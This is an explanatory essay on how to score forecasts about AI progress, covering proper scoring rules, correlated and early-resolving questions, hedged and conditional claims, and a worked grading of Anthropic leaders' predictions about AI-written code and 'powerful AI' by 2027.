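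Questions that can be settled before their deadline cause a related problem. Suppose a forecaster gave each of ten milestones a 30% chance of arriving by now and a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and three have arrived. Only those three questions are settled, all as "yes", so a grader who looks only at settled questions will conclude that the forecaster was far too cautious. If the grader also counts the other seven as "not yet", the 30% forecast matches the results so far exactly.

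Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one collection used to test AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in this way. Anyone who knew that these questions had already settled could work out the answers without forecasting. The researchers suggest using a question only if the grader could have confirmed every possible answer by the grading date.

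People who update their forecasts could exploit the same flaw. Metaculus gives the example of a question about whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only if someone lands. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before the answer came, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore assigns a score of zero to each day between an early answer and the planned closing date, and includes those days in the average.

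### What two years without the event tell us

Suppose one forecaster expects a milestone with a median wait of two years and another with a median wait of ten. Each assumes the same chance every year, about 29% for the first and 6.7% for the second. If two years pass without the milestone, the first forecaster looks wrong, and many people would say the second has won.

The first forecaster gave this outcome a 50% chance and the second gave it 87%, so the evidence favours the second forecast, which has the longer wait, by only 1.74 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now put about 64% on the longer one. Someone who initially favoured the shorter one by 4 to 1 should still favour it by 2.3 to 1.

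When a forecast's median date passes without the milestone being reached, that can never favour a rival forecast by more than 2 to 1. A forecast with a median two years away gives a 50% probability that the milestone won't be reached in that time. Even someone who said it would never be reached gave that outcome a probability of 100%, which is only twice as high.

The log losses of the two forecasters are 0.69 and 0.14. The difference is 0.55, which is the natural logarithm of 1.74. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. To update the odds between two forecasts, a person multiplies them by the probability that one forecast gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the gap between two log scores is the logarithm of the number to multiply by. Gneiting and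 Raftery credit this to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who called it the "weight of evidence". (This is the same Good whose dates for an ultraintelligent machine came too early.)

Likewise, the 90% and 60% forecasts gave the event a 10% and a 40% chance of not happening. The second figure is four times the first, so when the event doesn't happen, their log losses differ by the logarithm of 4.

No such rule applies to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). After two years, the score is about 0.20 years for the shorter forecast and 0.01 years for the longer one. The shorter forecast's score is about 17 times as large, but the evidence favours the longer forecast by only 1.74 to 1.

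The evidence for the longer forecast grows as the wait continues, reaching 4 to 1 after five years and 10 to 1 after a little more than eight. An early arrival would have been more informative than a short wait, since a milestone reached exactly one year in would have favoured the shorter forecast by about 3.8 to 1. These figures assume a constant yearly chance. If someone with a two-year median had given the milestone almost no chance of arriving in the first year, for example, its absence that year would have been very little evidence against their forecast.

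### Forty questions about one technology

Scoring more questions can give stronger evidence. Their log scores can be added, which is the same as multiplying the ratios, but only if the questions are independent.

If the four AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were independent, the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published would favour the domain experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If the questions were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold medal, and the ratio would fall to 3.7 to 1. The published figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth, because they give each question's probability separately.

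Correlation between scores becomes a bigger problem as the list of questions gets longer. If every pair of scores in a set of n has a correlation of r, their average is as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent scores. For forty questions, that is about three independent scores if r is 0.3 and about eight if r is 0.1. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI questions in general.

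Correlated questions also let gamblers win contests. Suppose twenty questions all resolve yes if AI progress speeds up and no if it doesn't, and the chance of a speedup is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% to each and is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 90% to each scores 0.01 if progress speeds up and 0.81 if it doesn't. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but they have an even chance of beating the honest forecaster easily. When many people enter, the winner will probably be someone who gambled on one outcome.

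Paleka and colleagues warn that the top system in a ranking of AI forecasters may owe its place to overconfidence that happened to pay off. They quote the winner of a human forecasting contest about 2022, who admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Sceptics can fairly raise the same doubt about people whose forecasts of very fast progress have done well since 2022. But they must also apply it to forecasters who expected little change in the economy and were right about several economic indicators at once.

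Metaculus sometimes changes the weight of tournament questions that are highly correlated with others. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and collecting new forecasts at the start of each. The results still aren't fully independent if the same trend in AI progress affects all the periods.

### Comparing a score with a baseline

A Brier score of 0.05 can be very good or very bad, depending on the questions. Even a forecaster who knows the true probability p of an event can expect a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A forecaster who answers only questions about unlikely disasters will therefore have a low Brier score even without skill.

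When a test mixes even-odds questions with questions about rare events, the Brier score gives the rare events very little weight. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% on every other question averages 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5% on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions averages about 0.10, which is the better score because lower is better. If the rare events are catastrophes, this ranking could be the reverse of what the public needs.

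Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered exactly the same questions. Otherwise, a grader needs a baseline, and Brier used the weather record. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, beating the 0.42 that a constant 30% forecast would have scored. The 30% figure relied on hindsight, since it rained on three of the ten occasions.

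Weather researchers often divide the improvement over a baseline by the greatest improvement possible. The resulting "skill score" is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts that only match the baseline. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. Suppose the baseline for a single question is 20%, and a forecaster also believes 20%. The baseline's Brier score is 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the same error count sixteen times as much when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster can therefore maximize the expected skill score by reporting about 1.5% instead of 20%. The distortion shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it can remain large for a short list of correlated AI questions.

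Subtracting a baseline avoids this problem, as long as the forecaster's own answer can't affect the baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracts the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast on the same question at the time of each forecast. The timing matters because questions get easier as news comes in. Someone who forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score after OpenAI announced o3 had an advantage over someone who answered a month earlier, and a fair comparison should remove that advantage.

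When forecasters answer different questions, a grader can estimate how hard each question was from how well everyone did on it. ForecastBench, the test on which AI systems caught up with superforecasters, subtracts this estimated difficulty from the Brier score for each question and then adds back an average difficulty, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains. Since March 2026, the ForecastBench leaderboard has converted the result into an index where 100 is perfect.

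A crowd is a poor baseline when everyone in it makes the same mistake. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the domain experts' average Brier score was 0.58 and the superforecasters' was 0.82. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but both groups did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25. Graders of AI forecasts should therefore use at least one baseline that doesn't depend on other people's opinions, such as a flat 50% or an extension of the existing trend, and choose it before they know the answers.

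### The forecaster's dilemma

After a financial crash or an earthquake, people ask who saw it coming. Grading forecasts only after such catastrophes makes even a proper score misleading. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015; final version 2017) that under this practice, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

Suppose a dramatic AI event has a 5% chance of happening each month, and it happens in five months out of 100. An honest forecaster says 5% every month, and an alarmist says 90%. If newspapers look back only at the five months when the event happened, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the honest forecaster 0.90. Over all 100 months, the honest forecaster scores 0.05 and the alarmist 0.77.

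Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. They compared an ideal forecast, which used all the available information, with an "extremist" forecast that was always far too high. The average error was 0.64 for the ideal forecast and 2.51 for the extremist forecast. But on the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the ideal forecast and 1.16 for the extremist forecast. The extremist forecast also scored better on those outcomes under the CRPS and the log score, so switching to a better formula doesn't help if the grader has already picked the cases by their outcome.

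If graders will look at a forecast on a yes-or-no question only when the event happens, the right answer is "yes" whenever the forecast counts. The forecaster therefore does best by saying 100%, whatever he or she believes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that such a forecaster faces no penalty for being wrong, because nobody checks the forecast when the event doesn't happen.

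The effect is strongest where events are hard to predict. In the simulation, it disappeared when the available information almost completely determined the outcome, because the ideal forecast was then close to the truth even in extreme cases. AI developments are far less predictable than that, so the problem seriously affects people who grade AI forecasts. For example, Eric Schmidt's correct forecast about famous mathematics problems attracted attention because AI then solved one. The forecast is evidence in his favour, but judging him as a forecaster would also require checking the predictions he made that nobody had a reason to look up.

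The same mistake can favour sceptics. An article that collects only warnings about years in which nothing went wrong will make anyone who always predicts calm look wise. Any list of past extinction warnings necessarily has this fault.

Forecasters who are judged this way can be punished severely, which gives other forecasters a strong reason to exaggerate risks. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were sentenced to six years in prison, but Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

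Graders can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases according to what the forecaster said, not what happened. They can take every event that forecasters gave a 5% chance and check whether about one in twenty occurred, which treats quiet months and dramatic ones alike.

Someone who cares most about extreme outcomes can use a weighted version of the CRPS. The grader decides in advance which thresholds matter and adds up the Brier scores for those alone, in every case, whether or not the outcome was extreme. For AI dates, this could mean scoring only the deadlines before 2030, because an early arrival would leave the least time to prepare. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to their simulation, with all the weight on extreme values, the ideal forecast scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. Their further tests suggested that weighted scores were often no better than the ordinary log score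 at telling a good forecast from a bad one.

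## Scoring hedged claims

A Brier score requires a probability, and most people who make public claims about AI don't give one. They say that something "may" or "could" happen, or that they "expect" it. Someone who says "may" is usually less sure than someone who says "will", but readers can't tell how much less from the word alone. A vague enough speaker can take credit if the event happens and deny having predicted it if it doesn't.

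Sherman Kent later headed the office that wrote the CIA's national intelligence estimates. In 1951, he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This alarmed the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the same sentence would get a Brier score of 0.04 if it meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

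In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed fixed meanings for words that express likelihood. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. He gave no number to "possible", "may", "might" and "could", because he wanted analysts to keep them for things they could neither rule out nor put odds on.

Readers often misread probability words even when a published table defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. The answers were closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even among volunteers who had the definitions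 in front of them. Budescu's team later found the same pattern across 24 countries, and that printing the numbers beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

In a 2012 study of Americans, Budescu and his colleagues also found that people's readings varied with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change. People who grade AI companies are probably no different. A chief executive's "may" will tend to sound like a promise to critics and like speculation to admirers.

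### Four ways to grade "may"

A grader can refuse to score a claim without a number. This is honest and sometimes the only fair choice, but if graders always did it, the people who make the vaguest claims would have the fewest recorded failures.

A grader can also take a hedge's probability from a published table. The same table then applies to friends and opponents, and nobody can adjust it after seeing the result. But the speaker never agreed to the table, and tables differ. The IPCC uses "likely" for probabilities of 66% and up, while US intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. None of these tables covers "may", which people in AI use constantly.

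Suppose two graders assign their own probabilities to a claim that AI "may" do something within a year. One reads "may" as 30% and the other as 60%. If the event doesn't happen, the claim scores 0.09 on the first reading and 0.36 on the second, where lower is better. If it does happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16, so the 30% reading now gives the worse score.

Anyone who chooses the reading after the outcome can therefore get almost any verdict they want. A friendly grader uses 30% for misses and 60% for hits. On events with an even chance of happening, this gives the speaker an average score of 0.125, which is better than the 0.25 that a forecaster who knew the true odds could expect. A hostile grader who does the reverse gives the same speaker an average of 0.425. The grader therefore has to choose the number before the outcome is known.

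A third option is to score the claim across the whole range and report both ends. The miss then scores between 0.09 and 0.36, which is often enough to settle a comparison. A sceptic who had given the event a 10% chance would score 0.01, which beats the speaker on every reading in the range. A rival who had said 45% would score about 0.20, which falls inside the range, so nobody can say who did better without knowing what the speaker meant by "may".

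The best way to score a hedged claim is to ask the speaker for a probability before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards people tend to remember what they meant as closer to what happened. If the speaker declines to give one, the scorer can record the refusal.

### Ninety per cent of the code

Dario Amodei made one of the most disputed hedged claims about AI on March 10, 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). While discussing jobs, he described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He said that in twelve months we "may" be in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

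The latest deadline for the 90% claim was September 10, 2025, and the deadline for the "essentially all" claim was March 10, 2026. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or what counts as code.

The 90% claim is most naturally read as covering all code everywhere, and on that reading it failed badly. In September 2025, two reporters at The Information, a technology news site, asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the claim, and it gave an F. The chatbot estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but better figures agree with it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Microsoft put the AI-written share of its own code at about 30% in April 2025. She also cites a study published in *Science* in January 2026, which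 found that AI wrote about 29% of the US Python functions it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub.

A more charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, used this reading when he graded the prediction in October 2025 in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Based on public statements and conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines the company merged into code that other employees might use. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If all useful code counted, including scripts run once and thrown away, he thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

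That same month, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Many journalists reported only the first statement. Greenblatt mostly blames Amodei for this, since Amodei could have corrected the record and had an interest in not doing so.

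Greenblatt also converted the claim into a probability. He reasoned that if "three to six months" meant a median of about four and a half, Amodei was giving the prediction roughly a 65% chance of coming true within six. A miss at 65% gets a Brier score of 0.42. Greenblatt estimated that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did. That is a real but modest win, and it reflects much less badly on Amodei than the F does.

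The company's figures went up in 2026. In January, Nolan reports, the head of Anthropic's coding product said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson put it at 70% to 90%. In February, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that the 90% had happened, "at least at some places". In June the company finally defined what it was counting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, and explains that its leaders' figure of "90% or more" included scripts and experimental code.

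| Claim | Whose code | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% by September 10, 2025 | Everyone's | Estimates of 20% to 40% | Date too early |
| 90% by September 10, 2025 | Anthropic's merged code | About 50% in October 2025 | Date too early |
| 90% by September 10, 2025 | Anthropic's, with throwaway scripts | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Impossible to grade |
| 90% by September 10, 2025 | Some teams at Anthropic | A minority of teams at about 90% in October 2025 | Probably true |
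| "May" be essentially all by March 10, 2026 | Everyone's | No good count | Probably a miss |
| "May" be essentially all by March 10, 2026 | Anthropic's merged code | 70% to 90% in January, over 80% in May | A miss |

Amodei was right if he meant that some teams somewhere would reach 90%, but that is a much smaller claim than the one his audience heard. On the other readings that can be graded, his date for 90% was too early, though perhaps not by much for Anthropic's own code. Greenblatt expected the company to reach that level 9 to 15 months after the prediction. The figure for May 2026, in month 14, doesn't settle whether it did. Anthropic calls the measure conservative because it misses some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include some that a program generated automatically.

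The hedge matters for the "essentially all" claim. Greenblatt complains that people often misquote the claim by dropping the "may", and he is right that this is unfair. The claim was wrong about Anthropic's merged code, and the penalty for that is 0.09 or 0.36 under the two graders' readings above, but 1 if the "may" is dropped.

Whether the prediction came true for everyone's code depends on what people count. Three days after the deadline, the technology blog Daring Fireball, in *Claim Chowder* (2026), judged that Amodei hadn't been exactly right, but that AI might well be producing 90% of all new lines by then, because people were using it to make programs nobody would otherwise have written. The blog offered no measurement, but the volume of code has certainly grown sharply. Anthropic notes that programmers saved about one billion changes on GitHub in 2025, and 275 million a week by the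 middle of 2026. The share of code that AI writes can therefore rise from a third to nine-tenths while people write as much as they ever did.

Amodei himself told Patel that the share of lines written by AI is "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers, which he did not say in March 2025. Greenblatt had guessed that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive.

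### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic has also made a much larger prediction, about "powerful AI", that isn't due yet. Amodei, who also calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do working remotely, and runs as millions of fast copies.

The hedging around the date varies between documents, as Greenblatt found in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). Amodei's original essay stated that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House. In its blog post about them, it wrote "we expect" powerful AI "in late 2026 or early 2027", citing the essay as its source. In the recommendations themselves, it wrote that such systems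 "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also predicted without hedging that powerful AI would arrive during the current administration, which ends in January 2029.

If nothing arrives in time, the penalty depends on whether the grader scores the sentence with "we expect" or the one with "could". "We expect" is close to "we believe", which Kent's table lists under "probable", so 75% is a fair reading and the penalty would be 0.56. Greenblatt thinks "could" might mean something above 25%, which would make the penalty as little as 0.06. He settled on 50% for grading, which would make it 0.25.

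Greenblatt also wrote a test, since Anthropic hadn't. Under his test, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research and development without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at any one company or laboratory in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems "obviously don't seem capable of any of these" by the start of July 2027. Here "any" could mean that failing one part is enough or that AI must fail all three, though he adds that the AI research part is the minimum.

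Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. If it doesn't arrive, the result will favour his forecast over Anthropic's, treated here as 50%, by less than 2 to 1 (94% against 50%). If it does, the result will favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1 (50% against 6%). He accepts that a single failure at 50% shouldn't change anyone's views much, but he wants Anthropic to admit the failure if it happens.

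Because July 2027 was a long way off, he also worked out what 2026 should look like if Anthropic was right. By June, AI would be making Anthropic's research engineers almost three times as fast and would usually complete tasks that take an employee two weeks. He himself expected much slower progress. If the trend he relied on continued, then by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80% of the time.

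AI passed both of those marks by June, so his trend was about half a year too slow. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as without any AI, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. That is close to the speedup on the faster timeline. But 16 hours is two working days, far short of two weeks. Greenblatt had written that if both signs appeared by June, he would raise his probability from 6% to about 15%, so he would still have thought the prediction unlikely.

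### Has the date moved?

Anthropic doesn't seem to have formally withdrawn the prediction, but Amodei's later statements point to a somewhat later date. In January 2026 he wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be "only 1–2 years" away, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that month. A month later Patel asked him directly what year he predicted. He said he was at least 90% sure of a country of geniuses within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. Asking the speaker worked here, because a 50% chance by February 2028 or February 2029 is much easier to grade than "we expect".

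It also seems less confident than what Anthropic had told the White House. So does a forecast by his co-founder Jack Clark. In May 2026, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that month. Training a successor is only one thing that powerful AI should be able to do, so someone who thought powerful AI more likely than not by early 2027 would probably put the chance of that one ability almost two years later well above 60%.

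In June 2026 Amodei wrote that we are "likely" to get powerful AI if the trends in AI progress continue "for only a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. His original window overlaps with this one only at its end, if at all. He did tell Patel that he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two, so he can fairly say he warned people. But a grader should still score the two forecasts separately. Otherwise, forecasters could avoid every miss by moving the date shortly before it arrives.

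Spending is another clue to what people believe, but it is hard to interpret because the same spending can fit a wide range of beliefs. In February, Amodei explained why Anthropic hadn't bought far more computing power. If the geniuses come in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, he said, "you go bankrupt" (Ma 2026, in Fortune). Someone who was 80% sure of 2027 would still be foolish to accept a 20% chance of bankruptcy, so this caution doesn't show that Amodei doubts his own dates, though some took it as a sign that he does.

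Progress has since sped up. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation. He wants the industry to slow down, and in November he proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If a slowdown pushes powerful AI past July 2027, Anthropic's March 2025 prediction would still be a miss because Anthropic made no exception for a slowdown, though its defenders may say that the prediction no longer counts.

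### When one part of a claim comes true

"Powerful AI" is a compound claim, meaning it bundles several predictions together. Amodei's definition mentions proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, building difficult software from scratch, and working alone for hours, days or weeks. Some of this has happened. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

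The worst way to grade a compound claim is to judge it only by its most impressive part. Averaging the parts isn't much better, because the speaker can raise the score by adding easy ones, as happened with Kurzweil's roads. A claim that one system will do several things is true only if the system does all of them. The grader should also publish a verdict on each part, since these verdicts are informative even while the whole claim is undecided.

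| Part | Evidence | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | The Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 | Met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Tasks of at least 16 hours by June 2026 | Hours met, weeks not shown |
| Writes extremely good novels | No agreed test | Impossible to grade as worded |
| Does virtually all AI research and development (from Greenblatt's test) | Anthropic wrote in June that AI couldn't yet fully design and build its successor | Not met by June 2026 |

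Even a single part may be hard to score. Greenblatt points out that "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks" could refer to how long a person would need or how long the AI works, and AI is often much faster. A forecaster whose work appears on Planned Obsolescence, a site about AI, had a similar problem after predicting that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer AI proved a series of theorems, which is different from getting a paper into a particular journal. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had plainly failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous.

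When one part of a prediction comes true, the new chance of the whole is its old chance divided by the chance previously given to that part. The whole can't be more likely than any of its parts, so someone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance must have given theorem-proving at least 50%. If they gave theorem-proving 80%, then once it happens, their chance for the whole should rise to 0.5 divided by 0.8, or about 63%. Someone who gave the whole 6% and theorem-proving 60% should move to 10%. Both estimates go up, but they remain far apart.

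The theorems are much stronger evidence against people who doubted the mathematical part of the forecast. Anyone who gave powerful AI an even chance must have given AI at least a 50% chance of solving a famous problem by now. Someone who gave that 5% did at least ten times worse on it. Anthropic's forecast can therefore score better than those of sceptics about mathematics this year and still fail next July.

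### Charity and strictness

Greenblatt's grading of the code prediction is a good example of charitable scoring. He chose the reading most favourable to Amodei that still resembled what Amodei said, stated that a harsher reading was also reasonable, and found that the prediction failed anyway. A miss under a generous reading is much more convincing than one that depends on the grader being strict.

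Reading a claim charitably is most useful for working out what it was about, and much less useful for judging numbers and dates. Some listeners thought Amodei had predicted mass layoffs of programmers, a mistake that checking the transcript corrects. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, as though these figures were about the same. Graders who accept that make the number pointless, because at 70% people or other tools still write three times as much of the code as they do at 90%.

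The serious objection to strict grading is that it teaches people to avoid testable predictions. As far as Greenblatt knew in late 2025, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for this kind of AI. OpenAI had announced March 2028 for automated AI research, but called it a goal. If the one company that names a date is mocked for it, the others will learn not to name one. Greenblatt worried that his article would add to this problem, and promised to make a special effort to praise chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions.

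Praise may help, but graders can also penalize vagueness. At present, a claim that nobody can grade usually carries no penalty. Graders could instead give every such claim a Brier score of 0.25, as if the speaker had said 50%. A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate could then expect a better score by being specific, unless the chance is exactly 50%, in which case the scores are equal. But an overconfident forecaster whose "90%" claims come true only half the time would average 0.41 and do better by staying vague.

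This wouldn't persuade an executive who cares more about headlines than about average scores, but it would let readers see the difference between two claims Clark has made this year. In October, he wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", which no event could prove wrong. He also gave a 60% chance that a model will train its own successor by the end of 2028. If none has, his penalty will be at least 0.36, and he deserves some credit for taking that risk.

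## Scoring conditional claims

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition fails, even if it gives an exact probability. For example, a forecaster might write, "If governments pass no new AI regulation, there is a 70% chance that AI will do most office work by the end of 2027." The forecaster has given no probability for what happens if governments do pass new regulation.

The standard rule for a forecast such as "70% if governments pass no regulation" is to score it as usual if they pass none, and to void it if they do. Prediction markets likewise refund traders when the condition fails. Alexander lists the nuisance of these refunds among the reasons markets have been slow to try conditional questions.

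A conditional forecast is void if its condition never held, and it should be left out of the forecaster's average. Scoring it as a Brier score of zero would treat it as a perfect forecast, so someone whose conditions never held would get the best possible average.

### Why voiding keeps forecasters honest

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty needs only one more step here. Suppose the condition has probability c of holding. The forecaster believes that the event has probability p if it does, but reports q. A void forecast carries no penalty, so the expected penalty is:

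> c × [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

If the forecaster can't affect c, the best report is still q = p, even when c is unlikely. An unlikely condition shrinks every expected penalty, so the forecaster has less reason to think hard.

The argument fails when the forecaster can influence the condition. Suppose an adviser believes there is a 70% chance of some milestone if AI is not regulated, and a minister will regulate AI only if the adviser puts that chance at 90% or more. If the adviser says 70%, the minister does nothing and the adviser can expect a Brier score of 0.21. If the adviser says 90%, the minister regulates and the forecast is void, so there is no penalty. An adviser who cared only about the score would exaggerate, and nobody could detect this from the adviser's scores.

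### One forecast, four outcomes

The table shows the four possible outcomes for the forecast about office work and compares it with the joint claim that governments will pass no regulation and AI will do the work. A forecaster who gives "no regulation" a 60% chance, and AI doing the work a 70% chance if there is no regulation, should give the joint claim 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%.

| Outcome | Conditional forecast at 70% | Joint claim at 42% |
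|---|---|---|
| No regulation, AI does the work | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| No regulation, AI doesn't | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Regulation, AI does the work anyway | Void | 0.18 |
| Regulation, AI doesn't | Void | 0.18 |

The joint claim always gets a score, but that score mixes a judgement about politics with one about AI. A second forecaster who gave "no regulation" an 84% chance, and the office work a 50% chance without regulation, would also arrive at 42%. The two forecasters disagree about both subjects but would get the same score in every row. Scoring the 70% itself as a joint claim would be worse, because a new law would then give the forecaster a penalty of 0.49 for something they never predicted.

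Asking for two probabilities, one that the condition holds and one that the event happens if it does, is better than asking for a single joint probability. Under the log score, the two penalties add up to exactly the penalty for the joint forecast. For example, a forecast might give a 60% chance of no regulation and, in that case, a 70% chance that AI does the work. If both happen, the log losses are 0.51 and 0.36. The total is 0.87, the same as for a 42% forecast on the joint claim. Splitting the forecast doesn't change the total score, and it lets readers see which half was wrong.

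The success in the third row doesn't belong in the score, although the forecaster seems to deserve a hit, since AI that does most office work despite new regulation would presumably have done so without it. The problem is that the matching misses are void. Suppose the event has a 30% chance under regulation. A grader who counts the hits under regulation but voids the misses will score the forecast 72% of the time, and the event will have happened in three-quarters of the scored cases. A forecaster who believes the chance without regulation is 70% would then do best by saying 75%. People should still learn from the success, because it is good evidence about AI.

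The order of events matters too. If AI does the work in March 2027 and alarmed governments respond by passing a law in October, voiding the forecast would discard a success because of a law it led to. A grader can instead score only the deadlines up to the day a law passes, as with events that haven't happened yet. This requires the forecaster to assign probabilities to a range of dates, and the timing of the law must not depend on how close AI is to doing the work.

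### How forecasters can abuse conditions

The condition "no new regulation" is vague because a state law or a voluntary agreement might or might not count. Amodei mentions a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that advocated steps similar to Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Graders could disagree about whether that accord is regulation or advice.

Suppose a forecaster makes 100 conditional forecasts at 70% and the predicted events happen half the time. The average Brier score should be 0.29. If the forecaster gets half the misses voided by pointing to some new rule, 50 hits and 25 misses remain. The average improves to 0.22 and the hit rate rises to 67%, so an overconfident forecaster now looks well calibrated.

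Forecasters can make bold claims at little risk by attaching conditions that rarely hold. Someone who predicts disaster with 99% confidence in ten forecasts, each with an independent condition that has a 5% chance of holding, has a 60% chance of never being scored. Attaching several likely conditions to one forecast has a similar effect, since five independent conditions that are each 80% likely will all hold only about a third of the time. Graders should therefore publish how many of a person's forecasts were void, and ask in advance how likely the person thought each condition was.

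A forecaster can also add the condition after the event. An unconditional forecast of 70% already includes the chance that governments will step in, so a new law doesn't void it. Voiding it would be unfair to a rival who gave a lower number because they expected the law.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't been clear whether it was predicting when milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody held AI back. Its published materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. They decided to make all later forecasts conditional on AI "going as fast as is technically feasible", which they thought more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns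 were.

They announced this before the dates fell due, so it isn't an excuse for a miss, but it does make the older forecasts awkward to score. A grader should probably score those as unconditional, because the published materials implied they were, and show the conditional score alongside.

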